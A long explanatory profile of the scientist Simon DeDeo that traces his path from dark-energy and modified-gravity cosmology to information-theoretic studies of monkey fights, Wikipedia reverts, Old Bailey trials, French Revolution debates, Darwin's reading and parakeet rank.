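# Simon DeDeo: from astrophysics to cognitive and social science at Carnegie Mellon

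## Training in astrophysics and cosmology, 1996–2009

Simon DeDeo is a cognitive and social scientist who trained as an astrophysicist. He is a professor in the Department of Social and Decision Sciences at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to the university's *Faculty* page, and runs the Laboratory for Social Minds there. On the Santa Fe Institute's wiki page *Simon DeDeo*, he describes the group's subject as "cultural flourishing", meaning how people organise themselves to build nations, create art or discover truths. He is also an External Professor (an affiliate whose main post is elsewhere) at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico. Most of his work applies mathematics to large records of what people have said and done, such as court transcripts and Wikipedia edit histories. He began this work after about a decade in cosmology, the study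 of the universe as a whole.

DeDeo's *Curriculum Vitae* (last updated around 2022) lists an A.B. in astrophysics from Harvard in 2000, with a thesis on anomalous X-ray pulsars, a class of neutron stars (the very dense remnants of exploded stars). One of his two advisers, Dimitrios Psaltis, later wrote seven papers with him. In 2001 DeDeo completed Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's one-year master's course, with a thesis on the cosmic microwave background. This light dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang (Simons Foundation, *Adrian Bayer*, 2026) and now reaches us as microwaves. He took his Ph.D. at Princeton in 2006 with the thesis "Dark Energy: Theory and Observational Prospects". He then held fellowships at the Kavli Institute for Cosmological Physics in Chicago from 2006 to 2009 and at the University of Tokyo in 2009.

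DeDeo started his doctorate at Princeton in 2001, and his time there changed what kind of physicist he wanted to be. In an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, he recalls that he had gone into cosmology for the beginning of time and the origin of space. At Princeton, he says, much of the most interesting work lay between theory and data, and many of the "most charismatic people" in the programme were analysing data. One of them was his adviser, David Spergel, who conceived NASA's 2001 Microwave Anisotropy Probe and used its measurements to work out the age and composition of the universe, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *The IAS Questionnaire*. DeDeo says he learned at Princeton that "you can learn a lot by looking", and he describes his later work on societies in the same way, as gathering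 a lot of data and then searching it for signatures of interesting theoretical properties.

He gave this account after he had changed fields, when he had a reason to see continuity in his work, but the papers support it reasonably well. In most of them he takes a theoretical possibility and asks how it would affect something a telescope could measure.

### The sound speed of dark energy

Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, and it accounts for most of the universe's energy. It might be a cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that is the same everywhere and at all times. It might also be quintessence, a substance with negative pressure whose density can vary over time and from place to place. Cosmologists usually try to tell the two apart by measuring the ratio of pressure to energy density, written $w$, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological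 constant. In *Effects of the Sound Speed of Quintessence on the Microwave Background* (2003), DeDeo, Caldwell and Steinhardt studied a different property, the speed of sound in quintessence.

The speed of sound in a medium is the speed at which a pressure disturbance crosses it, and it determines whether the medium can form clumps. Gravity pulls a slightly dense patch together. Pressure pushes back, and the push travels at the speed of sound. In many quintessence models that speed equals the speed of light, so pressure smooths out lumps on all but the very largest scales. If the speed is near zero, pressure is too feeble to resist, and quintessence gathers in the gravitational wells that dark matter has already formed. (Dark matter is the unseen matter that supplies most of the gravity in galaxies.)

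Clumping of this kind alters the microwave background. Light gains energy as it falls into a gravitational well and loses energy as it climbs out. In a universe with dark energy, the wells grow shallower while the light crosses them, so it loses less energy leaving than it gained entering. This is the integrated Sachs–Wolfe effect, and it strengthens the temperature differences between very large patches of sky. Quintessence that clumps adds its own gravity to the wells and partly offsets their decay, so the large-scale signal is weaker than it would be with a cosmological constant.

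To find out how much weaker, DeDeo and his co-authors modified CMBFAST, a standard program for calculating the microwave background, to set $w$ and the sound speed separately for every epoch. With $w$ fixed at −0.8, setting the sound speed to zero modestly lowered the largest-scale fluctuations. It made little difference whether the speed had always been zero or had only recently dropped, because this kind of quintessence is a negligible part of the universe until late in cosmic history. In models where quintessence already supplied roughly a tenth of the energy when the microwave background formed, the suppression was greater, and rapid changes in the sound speed produced bumps and wiggles in the large-scale signal.

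Observations at the time only hinted at such an effect. COBE, an earlier NASA satellite, had found weak fluctuations on the largest scales, but DeDeo and colleagues called its data indecisive. Part of the trouble is that the sky has room for only a few patches that large, and we have no second universe in which to measure more. DeDeo later told Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2014) that cosmology and human societies share this difficulty, because you can only run the tape once. On smaller scales, changes in other cosmological quantities can imitate most of what the sound speed does. *Measuring the Speed of Sound of Quintessence*, by Caldwell, Steinhardt and colleagues, had already found that the microwave background can separate a fast sound speed from a slow one if quintessence made up at least one per cent of the critical density (the density of a spatially flat universe) when that light set out.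 A sound speed different from that of light would show that dark energy is a changing fluid, but failure to find one would not rule out either candidate.

### Changing gravity without adding a field

Perhaps there is no dark energy, and gravity departs from general relativity when matter is spread very thin. Physicists write general relativity in terms of $R$, a measure of the curvature of spacetime. One popular proposal replaces $R$ with $R \pm \mu^4/R$, where $\mu$ is a small constant. Where curvature is high, as it was in the early universe, the extra term hardly matters. As the universe thins out and $R$ falls, the term grows and can make the expansion of the universe accelerate.

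Treated as an exact theory, the proposal adds a term that raises the highest derivatives in general relativity's equations for an expanding universe from second to fourth order. The higher-order equations need more starting values to make predictions, and each additional value is a new degree of freedom, in effect a new field that changes independently. These fields make some versions of the theory unstable and bring the theory into conflict with measurements in the solar system.

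DeDeo and Psaltis (2007), in *Stable, accelerating universes in modified-gravity theories*, treated $\mu^4/R$ as only the first term of a longer series that nobody had yet written down. Let $a(t)$ be the size of the universe relative to today. The expansion equation then has the form

$$\mathcal{G}(\dot a, a) + \mu^4\,\mathcal{F}(\dddot a, \ddot a, \dot a, a) = 0,$$

where each dot marks a derivative with respect to time. The method drops the $\mu^4$ term and solves what remains, which gives the history $a^{(0)}(t)$ that general relativity predicts. It then puts that known history into $\mathcal{F}$, which becomes a fixed function of time, and solves the whole equation again for $a$. The higher derivatives now belong to a solution already in hand, so they need no starting values of their own and the unwanted fields disappear.

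DeDeo and Psaltis used this method to obtain a spatially flat, stable and accelerating universe with no dark energy and about 30 per cent of the matter density that general relativity would require for flatness. They estimated the departure from Einstein's predictions in the inner solar system at around one part in $10^{35}$, far too small to measure. They acknowledged that the approximation holds only while the correction is small, and that by the present day it no longer is.

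A year later, they and Alan Cooney of the University of Arizona tested how serious that was. *Gravity with Perturbative Constraints* (Cooney, DeDeo and Psaltis 2008) carried the calculation one order further and required the second correction to be smaller than the first. For the present rate of acceleration, this limits $\mu^4/\rho^2$ (with $\rho$ today's matter density) to about 0.003. In their first-order formula, acceleration begins only when this ratio exceeds 1/36, or about 0.028, nearly ten times the limit. The version without dark energy also behaved like a fluid with $w = -2$, which observations at the time had ruled out. The earlier result therefore does not explain cosmic acceleration.

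The method still works if one restores the cosmological constant and adds the $\mu^4/R$ term as only a slight correction. The approximation is then valid for a universe like ours, and $w$ can differ slightly from −1. Cooney and colleagues concluded that measuring such a difference would not by itself prove that a new field exists, although physicists commonly assumed that it would.

Cooney, DeDeo and Psaltis (2009), in *Neutron Stars in f(R) Gravity with Perturbative Constraints*, then applied the method at the opposite extreme of density, using a correction proportional to $R^2$. The correction changed the predicted sizes and masses of neutron stars, but a slightly different assumption about how neutron-star matter responds to pressure would change them in much the same way. Measurements of mass and radius alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the two effects. The three researchers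 proposed observing how the stars cool, because cooling depends on the density deep inside.

### Tools for the later work

DeDeo groups these three papers under "Effective Theories for Gravity" on his Santa Fe Institute publications page, *Collective Cognition, Information Theory, and Social Phenomena*. An effective theory makes predictions at one scale without a full account of what happens at others. DeDeo and Psaltis had written that they remained "agnostic" about the next term in their series, and DeDeo used the word again in his Kavli IPMU profile, *Simon Joseph Dedeo*. He was a researcher at the institute, in Tokyo, from April to December 2009. In the profile, he asks when coarse-graining allows predictions "while remaining agnostic about microphysics". He also lists an interest in complexity in physical and biological systems, which he approached with information theory. By then he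 had been visiting the Santa Fe Institute for about a year.

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with a simpler one that keeps only chosen features. In *Information Theory for Intelligent People*, DeDeo (2017) gives the example of saying that someone was driving a car rather than a red Chevrolet with Massachusetts plates. Whether the lost detail matters depends on what the description is for.

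Shannon entropy puts a number on the loss. It is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, measured in bits, and it takes its name from the mathematician Claude Shannon:

$$H(X) = -\sum_i P(x_i)\,\log_2 P(x_i).$$

DeDeo explains it through the game of twenty questions. If your opponent thinks of a car half the time, and of a bird or a tree a quarter of the time each, it is best to ask about the car first. Half the time one question is enough and half the time you need two, so you need 1.5 on average, and the formula gives 1.5 bits. Coarse-graining by lumping bird and tree together as "not a car" leaves two equally likely options, or 1 bit. The missing half bit is the uncertainty between a bird and a tree (1 bit) multiplied by how often you would have to tell them apart (half the time). Shannon required any measure of uncertainty to add up in this way. Only his formula satisfies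 that requirement and three milder conditions, apart from the choice of units.

Entropy assumes that you know the true probabilities. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how surprised you will be, on average, if you expect distribution $q$ and events follow distribution $p$:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

An observer expects a coin to land heads nine times in ten, $q = (0.9, 0.1)$, but the coin is fair, $p = (0.5, 0.5)$. (DeDeo's tutorial swaps the two letters.) Heads contribute $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.9)$, about −0.42, and tails $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.1)$, about 1.16, for a total surprise of about 0.74 bits per toss. If the observer expects a fair coin and meets the biased one, the total is about 0.53 bits, so surprise depends on which coin is expected and which is real. In DeDeo's own illustration, someone who expects Einstein and gets DeDeo will see mostly the eating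 and sleeping they expected, while someone who expects DeDeo and gets Einstein will be shocked when a new theory of physics appears.

The measure appealed to DeDeo partly because it seems to correspond to something in the mind. He recounts that Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi tracked people's eyes while they watched film clips. For each patch of the screen, Itti and Baldi calculated the divergence between its colours at one moment and a second later. Viewers tended to look at the patches with high divergence rather than the brightest or most random ones.

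Bayes's rule says how to revise the probability of a theory $t$ after seeing data $d$:

$$P(t\,|\,d) = \frac{P(d\,|\,t)\,P(t)}{P(d)}.$$

DeDeo (2021), in *Bayesian Reasoning for Intelligent People*, uses an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A friend reports that a clairvoyant correctly predicted 100 coin tosses. You give clairvoyance a prior probability of one in a trillion, but the chance of guessing 100 tosses by luck is smaller than one in $10^{30}$, so Bayes' rule makes clairvoyance almost certain. If you then add the theory that your usually reliable friend is deluded or was tricked, with a prior of one in a million, it comes out a million times more probable than clairvoyance. The first answer was wrong because the list of theories was too short, although the arithmetic was right both times.

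KL divergence is also the average rate at which evidence builds up for the true distribution over the one the observer expected. In the coin example, each toss adds about 0.74 bits, so after ten tosses, someone who began undecided between the two coins would typically favor the fair one by odds of about 165 to 1.

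## The Santa Fe Institute and the turn to social behaviour, from 2008

The Santa Fe Institute, founded in 1984, brings physicists, biologists and social scientists together to study complex systems such as ant colonies and markets, which have many interacting parts and are hard to predict from any one of them. DeDeo began visiting in about 2008 and held the institute's Omidyar Fellowship for early-career researchers from 2010 to 2013. His biography in the Maryland Institute for Technology in the Humanities' *Final Performance Report* (2013) describes his subject in those years as "computation in the natural world", meaning how things that evolved, rather than things people built, process information. A troop of monkeys processes information in that what happened in the last fight affects who joins the next one.

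DeDeo has been an External Professor at the institute since 2014, and much of his work for it has been teaching. His CV lists lectures at its Complex Systems Summer School every year from 2010 to 2020, along with short research projects he supervised there. In 2017 he made two online courses. One, in seven parts, covers renormalization, a method from physics for working out how a theory changes as the description gets coarser. The other, in twelve units, covers maximum entropy methods, which choose the probability distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit the known facts, because it assumes the least beyond those facts. In 2020 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, awarded DeDeo and David Kinney of the Santa Fe Institute $229,639 for a training institute in cultural analytics, the statistical study of culture.

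In his main studies from this period, DeDeo took large records of behaviour, discarded nearly all of their detail and looked for regularities in what was left.

### Who joins a monkey fight

In *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (2010), DeDeo, David Krakauer and Jessica Flack used a record of fights among monkeys to infer the strategies that could have produced it. Game theorists usually assume the payoffs and work out which strategies would do best, but in most animal societies nobody knows the payoffs. Krakauer and Flack were both at the Santa Fe Institute, and Flack also worked at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia, where the monkeys lived.

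The group included 48 socially mature pigtailed macaques. Over four months, observers watched for 158 hours and recorded 1,096 fights. The analysis used only the names of the monkeys in each fight, not who attacked, who was the target or who stepped in.

For any two monkeys A and B, the researchers counted how often B appeared in the fight straight after one involving A. A monkey that fights constantly will seem to follow everybody, so they subtracted the count they would expect by chance:

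$$\Delta P(A \to B) = \frac{n_{AB} - \bar{n}_{AB}}{n_A}.$$

Here $n_{AB}$ is the number of B's fights that came directly after one of A's, and $n_A$ is the number of A's fights. To get the chance level $\bar{n}_{AB}$, the researchers shuffled the order of the fights many times and averaged the count. A positive $\Delta P$ means that B is more likely than usual to fight after A has fought. They also calculated $\Delta P$ for pairs, such as the chance that C fights after A and B have fought together. A big fight did not predict another big fight, but membership carried over from one fight to the next far more than expected by chance.

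They then used these numbers as decision rules in a simulation. A random pair starts a fight, and everyone in the group decides whether to join the next one based on who was in the last. Several monkeys or pairs in the last fight may influence a monkey's decision in different ways, so each rule had a cautious version, in which the monkey joins only if all of these influences favour joining, and a bold version, in which one is enough. The sizes of the simulated fights differed enormously.

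| Rule | Cautious version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|
| One monkey responds to another | Fights stay small | Fights stay small |
| One monkey responds to a pair | Matches the real fights | Fights engulf the group |
| Two monkeys jointly respond to one | Fights engulf the group | Fights engulf the group |

Only the cautious response to pairs worked. This suggests that the macaques kept track of who had fought alongside or against whom, and no single troublemaker could account for the pattern. That memory seems to harm the group, because the rule produces larger fights than one-to-one responses do, and the monkeys suffered more biting and wrestling on average when fights were larger.

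The pair rule also has far more parameters with which to fit the data. With 1,128 possible pairs and 48 monkeys to respond to them, it has about 54,000, against 2,304 for the one-to-one rule, and all of them come from 1,096 fights. DeDeo and colleagues found that it still scored better under the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, though they described their estimate of how many parameters really mattered as "very preliminary". Stronger evidence is that the match got worse when they reassigned the same numbers to different monkeys, so the monkeys' identities mattered. The rule fitted the most and least powerful monkeys poorly, so they may have been doing something else.

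DeDeo's *Popular Talks & Press* list at the Santa Fe Institute includes a New Scientist article headlined "Monkeys' art of war has lessons for human conflict". The study covers one captive group of one species. The researchers expected memory to matter in wild groups too, but with a noisier signal.

### Cooperation and reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, which makes it an unusually full record of people working together and quarrelling. In *Collective Phenomena and Non-Finite State Computation in a Human Social System*, DeDeo (2012) turned the history of each article into a string of Rs and Cs. R stands for a revert, an edit that undoes someone else's work by restoring an earlier version, and C, for "cooperate", stands for every other edit. A program can find the reverts by comparing checksums (short codes computed from the text), which are identical for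 identical versions of a page. The eleven edits made to the article on George W. Bush on 21 March 2006 become CCRCCRCCCCC.

This coding ignores what the edits meant. A vandal who blanks the page usually gets a C, because blanking seldom restores an earlier version, and the editor who repairs the damage gets an R. DeDeo concedes the point about vandalism and agrees that finer categories would be desirable, but he argues that reverts are still a natural class for studying conflict. Earlier researchers had linked them to disagreement, and Wikipedia's "three revert rule" pushes editors to settle disputes in some other way. These are reasonable grounds for treating R as a rough sign of conflict, but they give less support to the use of C, which records only that an edit was not a revert.

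DeDeo wanted to know how much memory a process needs to produce strings like these. A finite-state machine models a process whose memory is limited to a fixed number of internal states. The simplest has one state and no memory. If each edit has a 10 per cent chance of being a revert, a run of $k$ cooperative edits has probability $0.9^k$, which is about 35 per cent for ten edits, 0.5 per cent for fifty and 0.003 per cent for a hundred. This probability decays exponentially, falling by the same factor with every ten further edits.

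Extra states delay the decay but cannot prevent it. Suppose a page can be calm or contentious, with fewer reverts when it is calm. The longer a run without reverts lasts, the more likely the page is to be calm, so the chance of a revert falls for a while. Once the page is almost certainly calm, a longer run adds no information, and the chance of a revert levels off.

The general proof puts the machine into a matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another while producing a C. Multiplying the matrix by itself $k$ times gives the probability of $k$ cooperative edits in a row, and for large $k$ the largest eigenvalue dominates the result. That eigenvalue is below one unless the machine can get stuck producing C forever. The probability of a long run after a revert therefore settles into a sum of exponentials:

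$$P(C^k|R) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,e^{-b_i k}.$$

DeDeo compared this with a model that counts cooperative edits and resets to zero at each revert:

$$P(C^k|R) = A\,(1 - p)\left(1 - \frac{p}{2^{\alpha}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{p}{3^{\alpha}}\right)\cdots\left(1 - \frac{p}{k^{\alpha}}\right).$$

In the counting model, the chance that the $k$th edit is a revert is $p/k^{\alpha}$, which keeps falling as the run gets longer. When $\alpha$ is one half, the chance of a revert halves when the run becomes four times as long. Longer runs are still rarer, but the probability of a run reaching length $k$ falls roughly as $e^{-2p\sqrt{k}}$ instead of exponentially in $k$.

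The Bush article was the most edited on the English Wikipedia, with 45,220 edits, and it had too many long runs for a simple machine. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.576. The data favoured the counter by odds of about 100 million to one, on a Bayesian measure that penalises unnecessary parameters by averaging over all the values a model's parameters might take. The data also favoured the counter for eight of the ten most-edited articles, with an average $\alpha$ of 0.55. The exceptions were the lists of deaths in 2007 and 2008, where editors mostly collect unrelated facts. The list for 2009 favoured the counter, which casts doubt on the idea that the exceptions arose because such lists give people less to argue about.

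"Non-finite" describes the counter, which has no upper limit. It does not mean that Wikipedia has infinite memory, and DeDeo points out that no finite amount of data could establish that. A finite-state machine with enough states can imitate anything in the record. On the Bush page, a sum of four exponentials came close to the counting model, but it needed eight parameters where the counter needed three, so counting gives the more compact description. DeDeo returned to finite-state machines for Wikipedia editing in a 2016 paper, *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*.

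The finding also does not show that anybody was counting. When DeDeo treated a change of editor as the end of a run, the very long runs disappeared, so they must have involved several people. The shorter single-editor runs also fit a counter better, though one of a different form. He noted that a mixture of editors with different finite memories could produce the same curve. A similar explanation could apply to the whole page if its level of conflict drifted over the years and the analysis pooled many periods of calm and conflict. DeDeo left open whether the memory lies in the text of the article, which every editor can see, or in the relations between editors.

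### Violence in the language of the Old Bailey

The Old Bailey is London's central criminal court, and published reports of its trials run from 1674 to 1913. They contain 121 million words on 197,000 trials, according to Sandra Blakeslee's *Computing Crime and Punishment* (2014) in the New York Times. Tim Hitchcock, a historian who had helped to digitise the reports, analysed them with DeDeo and Sara Klingenstein, who was a graduate fellow at the Santa Fe Institute for much of the project (Santa Fe Institute, 2014). They named their 2014 paper *The Civilizing Process in London's Old Bailey* after the sociologist Norbert Elias's account of how Europeans came to restrain violence as states took control of it.

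In *When Theft Was Worse Than Murder* (Nautilus, 2014), DeDeo introduces the subject with John Randal, who stood trial in 1674 for stealing plate and killing his housekeeper. The trial report describes the two crimes together. DeDeo thinks this was natural in a world that valued protecting property at least as highly as human happiness. If so, trials for violent and non-violent crimes should once have sounded much alike, then become more distinct as the courts came to treat violence as a separate problem.

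To test this, the three researchers sorted trials from 1760 to 1913 into violent and non-violent by indictment. They replaced each word of testimony with the set of synonyms it belongs to and counted how often each set appeared. The counts give two probability distributions for any period, $p$ for violent trials and $q$ for the rest.

KL divergence is an awkward way to compare them. It changes if you swap $p$ and $q$, and it becomes infinite if some set of synonyms turns up in violent trials and never in the others. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by measuring how far each distribution lies from their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

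$$JSD(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits you learn, on average, from hearing one word of a trial about which of the two kinds of trial it is, if both kinds are equally likely. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and one bit if they do not overlap. For a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten, it is about 0.15 bits per toss.

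Chance differences between two small samples always push the divergence up, so even identical kinds of trial would seem to differ a little. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, dealt with this by bootstrapping, drawing repeated samples from the data to estimate the bias and the margin of error. Their example is the 1820 trial of John Long for breaking the peace. An observer might know that about three-quarters of defendants were found guilty the year before, but only one in seven of those on Long's charge. The divergence between the language of guilty and not-guilty trials limits how much she can learn about the verdict from the testimony.

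Klingenstein, Hitchcock and DeDeo found that in the late eighteenth century the language of violent trials was practically indistinguishable from that of non-violent ones. The two then diverged over generations. This fits Elias's account, but they measured the language of published reports, and those reports changed too. Hitchcock has used text mining to test how reliable the reports are as evidence of what happened in court. In *Models of Argument-Driven Digital History*, he argues that plea bargaining was common early in the nineteenth century. Guilty pleas leave little testimony, so the mix of cases with testimony to analyse may have shifted. The 2014 paper does try to separate the effects of bureaucratic change from those of wider cultural change.

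The objection about lost meaning is harder to answer for the Old Bailey transcripts than for Wikipedia. Counting synonyms does not distinguish "he struck me" from "I never struck him", or a witness's words from a judge's. DeDeo offered an answer of sorts in April 2013, when he presented the Old Bailey work at Shared Horizons, a symposium for humanities scholars and computational biologists at the University of Maryland. In his abstract, which the Maryland Institute for Technology in the Humanities published, he argues that the patterns in the transcripts are often "oblique to boundaries" that a person would draw by hand from the official categories. On this view, coarse-graining can reveal slow changes that a reader of individual trials would miss. Historians are still needed to work out what those changes meant to the people in the courtroom.

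Accounts of the symposium differ in tone. In his list of press coverage, DeDeo describes Paul Voosen's article for the Chronicle of Higher Education as about "the fireworks" at the meeting, but does not say who disagreed or over what. In *The Beginning of a Beautiful Friendship?*, Voosen wrote that the organisers wanted to present the two fields as equals, though in practice the meeting offered digital humanists lessons from biology. Jeremy Leighton John, a curator who also spoke there, remembered "a beaming sense of anticipation". In the British Library's *Biohumanities Symposium at University of Maryland* (2013), he called DeDeo's approach a possible way to assess judicial procedures.

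After the paper was published, Brett Bobley told Blakeslee that it demonstrated "an important new way to do historical research". Bobley ran the digital humanities office at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which had co-sponsored the symposium, so he was already sympathetic to this kind of work. Mackenzie, Sainudin and colleagues were more cautious in *A nonparametric view of the civilizing process in London's Old Bailey*, warning that statisticians and humanists may both overlook how much the circumstances in which such records were produced shaped them. They argued that, without better methods, algorithms could suggest new questions about large historical archives but could not support strong empirical claims.

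## Indiana University and the Laboratory for Social Minds, 2014–2016

In 2014, the year the Old Bailey paper came out, DeDeo became an assistant professor in the School of Informatics and Computing at Indiana University. His CV also lists him on the cognitive science faculty there and gives 2016 as the end of the appointment.

His research group, the Laboratory for Social Minds, is slightly older than the post. Its web page dates the first meeting to 5 June 2013, under the name "Human Systems". At that time Sara Klingenstein and Galen Harrison were working on the Old Bailey, Robert Hawkins on Afghanistan and game theory, and Ronnie Garduño on collections of circuits. The group held its first dinner under the present name on 5 May 2015. By then Alexander Barron, a doctoral student in complex systems, and Jenny Huang, a mathematics undergraduate, were studying the French Revolution, and Jaimie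 Murdock, a doctoral student in cognitive science, was studying Charles Darwin. Torrin Liddell worked on common knowledge in networks, Jonathan Hawkins on how collusion spreads, and the classicist Adam Gitner on how language and culture evolve together. Bradi Heaberlin, an undergraduate who later published with DeDeo on Wikipedia, was working on anti-Semitism. Ben Kovitz, another doctoral student, was also in the group.

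The podcast People Behind the Science, which interviewed DeDeo in 2015, describes the lab's aim as understanding "both the origins and the possible futures of human society". In practice, the lab's members studied how individuals respond to what a group has already said or done.

### The first parliament of the French Revolution

The National Constituent Assembly sat from July 1789 to September 1791. Its thousand or more members had to govern France while deciding on its system of government. In *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (2017), Barron, Huang, DeDeo and Rebecca Spang, a historian at Indiana, studied how new ways of speaking entered the Assembly's debates and which of them lasted. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2018 and gave it the Cozzarelli Prize for the year's best paper in the behavioural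 sciences.

The team used transcripts that later editors had pieced together from minutes, notes and newspaper reports. They removed very common words such as "the" and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words, which left 44,913 speeches and about 4.8 million words.

A topic model then reduced each speech to a mixture of topics. Each topic is a list of words with a probability for each, so one topic might favour "tax" and "revenue" and another "bishop" and "clergy". The program finds these lists itself by searching for a set of topics, and a mixture of topics for each speech, that would make the observed word counts likely. With 100 topics, every speech becomes 100 proportions that add up to one. These proportions don't record word order, so they lose most of the speech's argument.

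Let $s^{(j)}$ be the mixture for the $j$th speech. Its novelty is its average KL divergence, or surprise, from the $w$ speeches before it. Its transience is the same measure taken against the $w$ speeches after it, and its resonance is the difference:

$$\mathcal{N}_w(j) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{d=1}^{w} KL\big(s^{(j)}\,\|\,s^{(j-d)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{T}_w(j) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{d=1}^{w} KL\big(s^{(j)}\,\|\,s^{(j+d)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{R}_w(j) = \mathcal{N}_w(j) - \mathcal{T}_w(j).$$

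Suppose there are two topics, taxation and the Church, and $w = 2$. Two deputies give speeches that are 80 per cent taxation and 20 per cent Church. A third reverses the proportions. His divergence from each of them is $0.2\log_2(0.2/0.8) + 0.8\log_2(0.8/0.2) = 1.2$ bits, so his novelty is 1.2. The fourth deputy keeps the third's mixture (0 bits) and the fifth divides his speech evenly between the topics (about 0.28 bits), so the third's transience is 0.14 and his resonance is 1.06. If the fourth and fifth had both gone back to the original mixture, the third's transience would have been 1.2 and his resonance zero.

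Most novel speeches in the Assembly were also transient. But resonance rose with novelty, which means that new patterns lasted longer than they would have if the Assembly had treated old and new alike. This bias held whether the researchers compared a speech with its immediate neighbours or with about 100 speeches on either side, roughly a day's debate, but it faded over longer periods.

They then looked at the 40 most frequent speakers, the Assembly's president and the committees, and compared each speech with the 36 before and after it. The table gives averages in standard deviations from the mean for all speeches. The last column shows how far resonance was above or below what the speaker's novelty would predict.

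| Speaker | Novelty | Resonance | Resonance against prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pétion (left) | 0.10 | 0.28 | +0.25 |
| Robespierre (left) | 0.11 | 0.18 | +0.14 |
| Cazalès (right) | −0.44 | 0.08 | +0.21 |
| Maury (right) | −0.46 | 0.07 | +0.20 |
| Vernier (left, tax specialist) | 0.55 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| President | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Committee introducing an item | 1.31 | 0.12 | −0.27 |
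| Committee member in debate | 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

Robespierre and Pétion, the celebrated radicals, introduced new patterns that others took up. Maury and Cazalès, the leading conservatives, kept to existing patterns and got others to do the same. All the right-wing speakers among the 40 had low novelty. But these are small shifts in averages. Robespierre's resonance was less than a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean, so the measure is of little use for describing any one of his speeches.

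The Assembly's committees, which met in private and brought their proposals to the full body, changed over time. Barron and colleagues fitted a model in which the link between novelty and resonance could change once, and the best-fitting date for the change was most often 31 October 1790. Before then, a committee's new proposals resonated about as much as anyone else's equally novel speeches, and its members had an advantage in the debate that followed. Afterwards, the most novel proposals had unusually little resonance. The researchers read some of these speeches and concluded that the Assembly was increasingly accepting committee proposals with hardly any discussion. Deputies, mostly on the left, had mastered the committee system and gained power that did not depend on oratory.

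This result makes it harder to treat resonance as a measure of influence. A committee that gets its way without debate has low resonance, as does a speaker whom everyone ignores, and researchers had to read the speeches to tell the two apart. Vernier's low score is ambiguous for the same reason. He may have failed to hold his listeners' attention, or he may have settled tax questions so thoroughly that nobody had more to say.

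High resonance is ambiguous too. A deputy will score well if he opens an agenda item that the Assembly then discusses all afternoon, whether or not he persuades anyone, or if a dozen opponents attack him in his own vocabulary. The agenda cannot fully explain high resonance, because the president, who enforced it, had low resonance, and committees introducing new items had less than their novelty predicted. But a topic model cannot distinguish agreement from rebuttal, and the researchers say they followed patterns of words rather than the ideas behind them.

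The topics seem fairly robust. Thompson, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2018), in *Lévy Flights of the Collective Imagination*, analysed four days of the debates in French and again in machine translation into English, and the results agreed. Such patterns are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of French vocabulary, but the agreement is not evidence either way on whether one speech caused another.

### Darwin, parakeets and Wikipedia's rules

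Murdock had used similar measures with DeDeo and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science then at Indiana, to study a single reader, Charles Darwin. Darwin recorded the books he read from 1837 to 1860, the year after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. For *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015) found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction books on his lists. They measured surprise, or how much each book diverged from the one before and from everything he had already read. Low surprise means exploitation, or staying with familiar subjects, and high surprise means exploration.

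To see what chance would produce, they shuffled his reading order 1,000 times, never placing a book before its publication date. Darwin averaged 10.78 bits of surprise from one book to the next, compared with 11.41 for the shuffled lists, so his reading was generally focused. It became more exploratory over time. A statistical model that used no biographical information placed one change in his book-to-book surprise on 16 September 1854, a week after he began sorting his notes on species. It placed a change in the other measure in May 1846, about four months before he started his long study of barnacles. The evidence for the 1854 change was much weaker, with odds of 14 to 1, compared with 479 to 1 for the 1846 change.

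Darwin exploited first and explored later, the reverse of what theories of search usually predict. Murdock and colleagues suggest that he may have explored earlier, before the notebooks begin, and they do not claim that he was typical. He also read the books in a more surprising order than they were published in, bringing together subjects that Victorian science had developed gradually.

In his work on animals, DeDeo studied how individuals learn their place in a group. Hobson and DeDeo (2015), in *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, analysed attacks in two captive groups of monk parakeets, a small South American parrot. Elizabeth Hobson, a biologist, had put together groups of 21 and 19 birds, most of them strangers to one another, and observed each group for 24 days. They ranked the birds by a circular rule, under which a bird has low rank if it suffers many attacks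 from low-ranking birds. They then generated random patterns of attack that would give the same ranks, to see whether the real attacks had any structure that the ranks didn't explain.

After the first six days, the birds began concentrating their attacks on those ranked just below them. Over the remaining 18 days, they attacked birds one to five ranks down 2.1 times as often as expected by chance in one group and 1.5 times as often in the other. (The second figure excludes one bird whose unwelcome attempts at friendship provoked many of the attacks on her.) Neither body size nor position in the enclosure revealed a bird's rank, but chains of attacks did. If A attacked B, B attacked C and C attacked D, then A tended not to attack D. Hobson and DeDeo inferred a feedback loop in which fights create ranks, and the birds work out the ranks by watching and use what they learn to choose whom to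 fight next.

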